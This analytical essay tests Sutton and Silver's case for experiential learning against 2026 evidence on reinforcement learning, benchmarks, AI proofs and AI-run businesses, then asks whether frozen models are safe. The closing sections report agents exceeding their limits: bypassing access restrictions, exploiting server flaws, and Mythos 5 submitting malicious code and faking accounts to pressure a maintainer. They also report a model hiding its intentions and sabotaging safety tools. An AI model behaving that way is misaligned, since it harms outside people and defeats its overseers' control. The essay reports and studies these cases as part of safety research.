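| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

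The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images, and six different training algorithms gave similar results. One original model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

A model with hundreds of tries could guess some AIME answers correctly, since each is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school-level maths set, and for 24 of these it had produced at least one sound solution. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

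Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to pretraining. A language model chooses from an enormous number of possible texts, and if it strays far from what it learned in pretraining, it will usually write nonsense and get no reward, so reinforcement learning keeps it close to what it already does. Their finding is probably the best experimental support for Sutton's view that starting from human data limits what a system can learn later. They suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as remedies, and they cite "Welcome to the Era of Experience".

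However, imitation did extend the model's range in their tests. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat the original however many tries each was given. This doesn't settle where the extra ability came from, because R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, but it is some evidence against the view that imitation is the problem.

### Longer training and harder puzzles

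One objection is that Yue and colleagues stopped too early, since they trained for only 450 steps in that experiment. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from the chip company NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, using about 16,000 GPU-hours and some 136,000 tasks. Average scores rose by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

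These gains are large, but they don't answer Yue and colleagues' objection, because the report includes no test that gives the model many tries at each problem. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

The run also shows that this training is far from able to continue on its own for a lifetime. The model's answers tended to become too alike, which left GRPO with little to compare, and performance sometimes collapsed. The researchers repeatedly had to restart the optimiser and replace the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting.

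Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give a much clearer example of a new ability. They based their problems on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, the program must recognise robots with a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries.

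Ordinary GRPO made no progress because all eight or sixteen attempts in a group failed and scored zero. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped only a little, and complete solutions stayed below 1%. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, reaching nearly 100% on puzzles that the model had not trained on.

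Anyone who had stopped the experiment after 400 steps would have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't do the task. But the model needed people to design the partial credit and decide when to remove it. On a separate set of problems about bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of skills, but badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

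### The evidence from 2026

The dispute has continued into 2026, with good evidence on both sides. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Shan Yang compares 20 publicly released models with the versions they started from, all of which could already reason at length. Yang splits each model's improvement into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, answering correctly more often when it does finish, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries.

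When the token limit was tight, most of the change from training came from models finishing their answers in time. On one group of physics and maths problems where training had helped under a 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 0.80. When the starting models had enough tokens, training mainly made them more reliable, and newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

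Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which tokens account for the improvement from reinforcement learning, which had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

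The original model could evidently produce most of a solution itself once something guided it at a few points. That guidance can still matter a lot, just as a chess player may play far better with advice on two moves per game. Given 256 tries, the combination also solved more problems than the trained model (67.5% against 61.4%), so training had reduced some of the useful variety in the model's answers.

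*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a model with 14 billion weights and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which would match a fall from 20 problems to 19 on a 30-problem test.

On the other side, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ran an experiment in which they knew everything in the model's pretraining data. They pretrained a small model on an invented game of replacing strings of letters according to fixed rules. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in two steps. Then they set problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the token limit, so the model had to discover shortcuts, such as turning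 "bae" into "a" directly.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 tries. A simpler method that only copied successful attempts stopped improving earlier and picked up many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, which compares successful attempts with failed ones.

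The same researchers got a similar result when they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the harder problems even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. It also tried a shortcut that it had never seen or needed in training, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

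Reinforcement learning taught the small model new shortcuts, but this depended heavily on pretraining. When the pretraining data covered the individual rules but included few chains of simplifying steps, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports another clear gain, on a more practical task. Its model writes program specifications, which state precisely what a program's output must satisfy. Given 256 tries per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterwards. The trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version didn't, and missed one that the earlier version solved. It also did better with 8 tries than the earlier version did with 256.

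These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In contest mathematics, where pretraining supplies a huge number of worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using the abilities it already has. It can add new abilities when the starting model has the component skills but rarely or never combines them, as long as some attempts earn a reward. The long period without improvement in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that many short training runs would end before such abilities appeared. All of these tests used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about what the largest companies' training achieves.

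The positive results support one part of Silver and Sutton's argument and weaken another. They show that learning from experience can go beyond what human data supplied. But the models learned in short episodes, with resets and with developers choosing the tasks, as AlphaZero did in chess. An agent apparently doesn't need a lifelong stream of experience to discover something new, so the case for streams has to rest more on adapting to a particular place and pursuing distant goals.

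### Longer episodes

Developers could get closer to a stream by making episodes longer. If an episode lasted two years, the office assistant's filing system would save more work before the reset than it took to set up. But longer episodes give less feedback for the time they take. With GRPO and 16 attempts per task, a two-year task takes 32 assistant-years and produces only 16 scores, each of which has to cover every decision in a two-year attempt.

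DeepSeek ran into a mild form of this problem. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 improved only modestly on those tasks.

Longer episodes work best in environments that developers can copy. They can copy a software project exactly, let 16 copies of a model work on it for days, and compare the results, but they can't copy an office along with its director and clients. Simulated offices might help, but the big world hypothesis implies that they will leave out some of what matters.

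### Cursor's updates

The coding-tool company Cursor has gone further towards having a model learn while in use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In a 2025 blog post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took about two hours at most.

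The post gives an example of a reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward comes from what users do, and the weights keep changing after release. But each episode is a single suggestion, so Tab's reward for an accepted edit is still 0.75 even if the edit causes a bug a month later.

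Javed counts Cursor's Tab and its coding agent, Composer, as continual learning, but he told Sequoia Capital that pooling everyone's data is inefficient. Only a company with many users can pool data this way, and each user's data has little influence. If 100,000 people contribute equally, one person's corrections make up 0.001% of the data.

Sutton wants a model to keep forming new concepts throughout its life, not just to receive frequent updates. When Sonya Huang asked him whether it would be enough to change a small number of a model's weights, he pointed to all the new concepts that a language model forms while it is being built. He wants that process to continue rather than happen once. Learning when to offer a suggestion is much more limited than forming new concepts. In the same interview, he objected to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual and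 it is the separate training phase that needs explaining.

### Kind or degree?

Most of the differences are matters of degree. Cursor could update its model every two minutes instead of every two hours, or keep a separate set of adjustments for each user. Developers can lengthen episodes, add rewards that arrive later, and let a model propose some of its own tasks. None of these changes would require abandoning language models, and each would make a model more like the agent that Silver and Sutton describe.

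Removing the resets is different because it takes away the comparison that GRPO depends on. An agent that meets each situation only once has to judge its progress against its own predictions, learn before the final result is known, and learn new things without losing what it already knows. Reinforcement learning has methods for the first two, but large language models have so far done well mostly without them, and nobody has shown that these methods work on a single stream of experience at the scale of those models. Sutton and Javed are right that current products don't learn this way. Whether people need them to depends on the job. Better episodic training may be enough for work that developers can copy and check, such as much of programming.

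## Have today's models hit the limits the argument predicted?

Silver and Sutton gave no dates or scores for judging their argument, so it must be turned into predictions before it can be tested. The table lists five that follow from their paper or from Sutton's interviews.

| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems built on human data will stall | Failed for language models as companies now train them; too vague to test for human data alone |
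| They won't produce knowledge beyond their sources | Failed in mathematics; too little evidence in laboratory science |
| Progress will come where rewards are grounded | Held where a computer can check results quickly; untested for slow rewards such as a patient's health |
| Language models can't predict what will happen, or adjust when they are wrong | Failed, at least in small game worlds |
| A model that doesn't learn in use will fail at long, particular jobs | Held so far, but frozen weights may not be the reason |

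### Has progress stalled?

Language models have kept improving quickly. The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In its November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and still found exponential growth on work that a computer can check.

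Silver and Sutton could answer that they predicted a slowdown only in progress from supervised learning on human data. But they didn't say how big a slowdown, and a new model may be better because of more text, a larger network or more reinforcement fine-tuning. AI companies rarely publish how much each of these contributed, so without a separate test, defenders of the argument can always credit improvement to reinforcement learning and blame any disappointment on human data. A fair test would be to train a series of ever larger models by pretraining alone and see whether their abilities level off.

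### Proofs that nobody had written

The prediction about new knowledge has failed in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. The proof covers half of one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The other half is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

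DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), an article in Chinese, lists two more results from the same announcement. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread. The proof also settles two other well-known conjectures. The other result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists have long assumed when estimating how hard other problems are. This is a good counterexample to Silver's flat-earth argument, at least within mathematics, because the model disproved the hypothesis even though it had presumably read many papers that took it for granted.

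On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number is never off by much more than the number's square root. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. There is still no readable version. Alpöge's attempt ran past 250,000 pages, and he is quoted calling it slop by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

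People contributed to both proofs. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he thought he could combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who checked the Yang–Mills proof, write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it rests on earlier work it doesn't properly credit. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so the proof still counts against the prediction.

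The two companies have disclosed very little about how they trained these systems. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues call the Yang–Mills result "LLM produced", and Claude is also a language model, so both systems almost certainly began with pretraining on human text. They very likely also had a lot of reinforcement fine-tuning, which has driven most of the recent gains in mathematics. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a proof checker supplied the rewards, or how many proofs the models practised on.

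The results therefore refute one part of Silver and Sutton's argument, because they show that a system that starts from human data can get past what people know. They fit another part, because the system did so in a field with the kind of test Silver and Sutton say new knowledge needs, one that doesn't depend on human approval. Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules. But when a checker passes a finished proof, that shows only that the proof is right, not that the model learned from such a checker.

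The Yang–Mills review also found a gap in automatic checking. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but people have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to guarantee that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

### Is mathematics a special case?

A year before these proofs, Patel brought up language models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to learning about the empirical world. He conceded that a system looking for a proof has a goal, though he denies that language models in general have one.

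The distinction is real, but it explains less than Sutton needs it to. Lean's rules provide a perfect transition model, because a given step always has the same result, but they don't determine which of the countless possible steps to try. In Sutton's own four-part design, that choice depends on the policy and the value function, which a system has to learn, so planning with known rules can still require a great deal of learned judgement.

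A better test of his reply would come from a field where nobody can work out the answer in advance. Machine-learning research is such a field, because even experts usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea helps. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks of this kind. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next one. Every model works with the same coding agent, so the benchmark measures the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

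The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses experimental computing. Matching the human expert's result with half as much computing scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, so where the expert needed 35 chip-hours, the model would need about 15. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The size of its lead is quite uncertain. There were only 24 experts for the eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

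Newer models reach a good result much sooner than earlier ones did. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores are still improving at the old pace, doubling about every 14.6 months.

Opus 5.5 is a frozen model, but it acted, saw what happened and changed its plans within its context window. That meets the looser standard in the 2025 paper, but it is a serious problem for Sutton's stricter one. His best answer is probably that these experiments are unusually convenient, because they run on a computer, finish within hours and return a number. The benchmark also supplies the research problem, so the model never has to decide what is worth studying.

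There is much less evidence from laboratory science. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* announces one lead from October 2026, in which Opus 5.5 agents found two candidates for magnetic semiconductors that work at room temperature. A candidate material is a prediction until somebody makes and measures it. Sutton's point about the empirical world is strongest here, but one lead is too little evidence to judge it by.

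### Games without instructions

Sutton also told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they won't change when something unexpected happens.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to testing this directly. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to act to find out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a baseline set by people playing for the first time.

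Early results on ARC-AGI-3 favoured Sutton. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and only 7.78% in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved the July score, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. Sutton's distinction would lead us to expect a system that could do new mathematics but couldn't work out a simple game.

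Much of the problem turned out to be memory. The official test software did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when OpenAI's engineers kept that reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

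Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Suppose the program predicts that a blue square will move one step to the right whenever the player presses a key. If the square stops at a grey line, the prediction is wrong and the model must revise the rule before planning again. In Sutton's terms, this is learning a transition model and planning with it. The system scored about 99% on the public games without any change to the models' weights. However, it got a second try, with a stronger model or setting, at any game where it had scored below 80.

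Newer models need less help. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in September tests Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and developed its own shorthand for a game's rules. The December figures in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Keeping only notes it chose to write | Keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
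| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

Sutton's claim is wrong for these games, because the models form expectations about what will happen and revise them. The gap between the two columns supports the more general idea that an agent needs continuous experience, since a model with the same weights does far worse when it loses most of its earlier experience. But the context window can evidently provide that continuity.

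OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, so results from smaller systems are useful too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs an open-source language model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then write the confirmed rules and the failed guesses into files. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with no training on the test games and no learned method of exploring.

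These worlds are so tiny, though, that a model can write down everything that matters about one of the games in a short program. According to the big world hypothesis, nobody could do this for an office. The ARC Prize team is working on a successor for early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

### Work that a computer can't score

The prediction about grounded rewards has held up best. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports two examples from METR's update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where software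 can't check the answer.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, published in August 2026, can be compared with TasteVal. TASTE consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would get 77%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may be barely better than chance.

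One model beat experts at research when it could run experiments and see the results, while another did poorly when it had to judge written proposals. Silver and Sutton would expect this. But the two benchmarks tested different models, and TASTE counts agreement with people as success. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Silver and Sutton make the same complaint about training on human ratings. Some of the gap could therefore come from how people measure open-ended work.

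The evidence also covers only the easy part of what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward. Software tests give a result within seconds or minutes. Silver and Sutton's examples, such as a user's resting heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide, change over months or years and depend on much more than the agent's actions. None of the successes above used a reward like that. The prediction also isn't very distinctive, because anyone who trains language models on checkable tasks would have made it.

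Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that his group had tested agents on open-ended research and found limits in their creativity and judgement, but that developers might overcome these limits in the near future.

### Businesses, research and a café

If frozen models can't learn a particular job, the problem should show up when they run a business. At the end of November, the AI safety startup Andon Labs tested this by having three leading models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports 12 sales in total and a loss for every business, ranging from $18 to $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). It had spent very little on advertising. A similar test in September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses*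 (2026), produced no revenue, and most of its agents were asleep for most of their 72 hours.

These results are weaker evidence against today's models than they seem. Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days. Even an agent that learned from every customer would have had almost nothing to learn from, because the 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total.

Data from inside AI companies covers more ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that each company's models should complete 80% of the time. The estimates are 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reports for real work by its own staff and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This fits the big world hypothesis, since real jobs depend on local details that benchmarks leave out. It fits equally well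 with the simpler explanation that real tasks are messier and harder to check.

In the most revealing case, which lasted for weeks, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with people to make the food. Mona hired staff, arranged the electricity and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context window.

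This is a very good example of the problem Sutton describes, an agent that has weeks of experience and learns little from it. Still, a simple list of past orders would have prevented the mistake with the gloves. Mona also kept ordering too much bread on some days and missing the order deadline on others. An agent can learn how much bread this particular café needs only by running it, but a file of daily sales might have been enough for that too.

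## Does the argument imply that current systems are safe?

An agent that can't learn how much bread a café needs may not seem like much of a threat to anyone. People who hear that today's models lack something essential to intelligence can easily conclude that the models are also harmless. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. General intelligence needs lifelong learning from experience.
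2. Current models don't learn that way.
3. Only a general intelligence is seriously dangerous.
4. So current models are not seriously dangerous.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Sutton holds the first two, at least when he states his view strictly. The third is the only one about danger, and it does not appear in his paper with Silver.

### Who draws this conclusion?

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton never call today's systems safe. They write that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks, but they don't say how risky current systems are. They mention general concerns about the misuse of "any AI", which includes language models. They also think a fixed system has a safety problem of its own, because it may fail to detect that its environment has changed, for example when a pandemic disrupts society or a critical piece of hardware breaks,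 and continue behaving in ways that are no longer appropriate.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes relevant remarks by Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that an agent able to respond to people's distress might turn out "safer than what we have today", which suggests he thinks today's systems pose some danger. Sutton comes closer to implying that current systems are safe. In a talk, he asked whether "these AIs" were threatening us and answered, "They don't even exist yet." That suggests that if people should worry about AI at all, it shouldn't be about the models they use now. But Sutton was objecting to fear of future AI, not assessing the safety of chatbots.

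The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises a September 2025 speech in which Sutton said that AI's reliance on human data hinders continual learning and that fear of AI is exaggerated. In the summary, he blames the fear on politics and on organisations that benefit from it, not on anything language models are unable to do, although a listener could easily connect the two claims.

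Sutton's February 2026 talk at UCLA, *The future of AI*, doesn't connect them either. Its abstract (Sutton, 2026) makes three main points: that AI which learns from experience will be much more powerful than today's, that people should avoid centralised control based on fear, and that they should embrace AI as the next step in the universe's development. The first point implies that present AI is weak by comparison. But a weak system can still do harm, and an unreliable one may do more harm than a reliable one because its users can't tell when it will go wrong.

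The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports his view that language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence. This view does not imply that they are safe either, because a technology can be hazardous now even if it never leads to superintelligence. Sutton evidently thinks misuse is possible, because he told reporters in July 2026 that openness about frontier knowledge reduces the risk of it, according to 金's Chinese-language interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026).

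Yann LeCun has come closer to the third premise. In May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He was talking about machines that might escape human control, so even he was not quite claiming that present systems can't do serious damage.

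### Harm without generality

In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American brokerage Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The program had no general intelligence and did not learn from its losses. It could send orders to the stock market very quickly, it had permission to do so, and nobody stopped it in time.

To cause harm, an AI system needs enough skill at some damaging task, access to something that matters, and something to prompt it, such as a malicious user, a careless instruction or a flaw in its training. It doesn't need to be good at everything. A model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software but bad at running a café could still help a criminal a great deal. The criminal would supply much of what Sutton thinks the model lacks by choosing the targets, remembering what had happened earlier and deciding when to change the plan.

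The third premise is more plausible if "seriously dangerous" means able to take control away from humanity without human help. To do this, an AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, deal with people trying to stop it, and handle years of situations its training hadn't covered. The big world hypothesis gives a good reason to expect a frozen model to do badly at this. However, this version of the argument leaves out many dangers that most people would call serious, such as a large cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

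The answer also depends on how much a model can adapt without changing its weights. Frozen models can already work out the rules of small unfamiliar games within their context windows. Running a power grid against opposition is much harder, but nobody knows how far this ability extends, and the argument holds only if it doesn't extend far.

### What Sutton means by a goal

Sutton's claim that language models have no goals is a claim about their intelligence. He told Patel that he likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without goals, Sutton said, a system is "just a behaving system". The claim can also seem reassuring about safety, since a system that isn't trying to achieve anything has no reason to hurt anyone, but Sutton doesn't use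 it that way.

Patel suggested that a language model has a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change the world. The model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. In this respect the model is like a weather forecaster, who can do better only by changing the forecast, whereas a gardener who wants wet soil can turn on a hose.

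This is a reasonable description of pretraining, but it doesn't fit reinforcement fine-tuning, where the reward depends on the model's own output. Sutton has conceded that a system looking for a proof has a goal. He treats mathematics as a special case because its rules are known in advance, but that affects only what the system needs to know, not whether it has a goal. His concession should therefore also apply to a coding agent that developers reward for working software.

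Pretraining alone can also produce behaviour that looks goal-directed, because the people who wrote the text had goals. Suppose a network learns only to predict the moves of strong chess players. If its opponent blocks an attack on one side of the board, the network will tend to choose what a strong player would do next, which may be to attack on the other side. An opponent would be wise to assume that the network is trying to win, even though it was trained only to predict moves.

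So the training objective doesn't settle the matter, and it makes more sense to look at behaviour. In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed a simple test, which is whether something changes its path to reach the same end when it is blocked. Iron filings moving towards a magnet follow a fixed path, so if someone puts a card in the way, they just press against it. Romeo, if someone builds a wall between him and Juliet, finds a way over or around it.

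### Agents that went too far

By James's test, some agents with frozen weights had goals in 2026, at least for the length of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude got around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee, or evaded the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

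Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed over the summer. In those incidents, Mythos 5 (one of the company's most capable models) and an unreleased research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety testing.

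Researchers have published the most about a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

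OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the two models took 19 unsanctioned actions in total. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted, but it still calls the incident serious.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do in an attacker's hands. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's assistant would do such things. The lack of harm is also limited evidence of safety, because whether malicious code does damage depends partly on whether somebody accepts it.

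In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to test whether the models had failed to realise that the people were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

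This is a problem for the hope that a model can't be dangerous without really understanding consequences. The model could state the consequence correctly. Perhaps it didn't use that knowledge when it chose its actions, but a maintainer affected by those actions would be no better off.

Most of these aims came from the people who set the tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its own summer incidents in September, it found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. They didn't coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are a partial exception, since some came from the company's everyday use of Claude, but they were milder.

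Some evidence suggests that current systems can have aims nobody assigned. Anthropic has published case studies in which a model acts on a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a more direct test of what reward training can do. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained an experimental model on coding tasks that the company had used to develop Claude. The model began to conceal its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do either. The researchers had deliberately given it information about ways to cheat on such tasks, so the experiment shows that reward training can produce these results, but not that it usually does.

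Sutton could reply that none of these systems has a lasting goal, since each conversation starts afresh. That is a real difference from the agents he wants to build, but Mythos 5 didn't need a lasting goal to create the fake accounts, which it did within a single task.

### What frozen weights are good for

A more modest reassurance is still justified, because a model that can't learn in use has some limits that matter for safety, and its developers can test it more thoroughly before release.

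To see one of the limits, suppose an agent tries to break into 1,000 computer systems and discovers a useful trick on the tenth. If the agent learns by updating its weights, it may get better at attacking the other 990, and nobody could easily find or remove the trick in the network. A frozen model has to keep the trick in its context or in a file of notes. Notes work well enough for many purposes, but a person or a monitoring program can read and delete them. Even if a thousand copies each learn something different, their weights don't change.

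The advantage in testing is easier to quantify. If a model shows no failures in n independent test runs, its developers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n:

3,000 runs without a failure → failure rate below 3/3,000 = 0.1%

A test result for a frozen model still applies to the same weights a year later. Cursor's Tab model can change within about two hours, so a test result from the morning might not apply to the version users have that afternoon. An agent that learned separately from each user would be even harder to test, because each user would soon have a different version.

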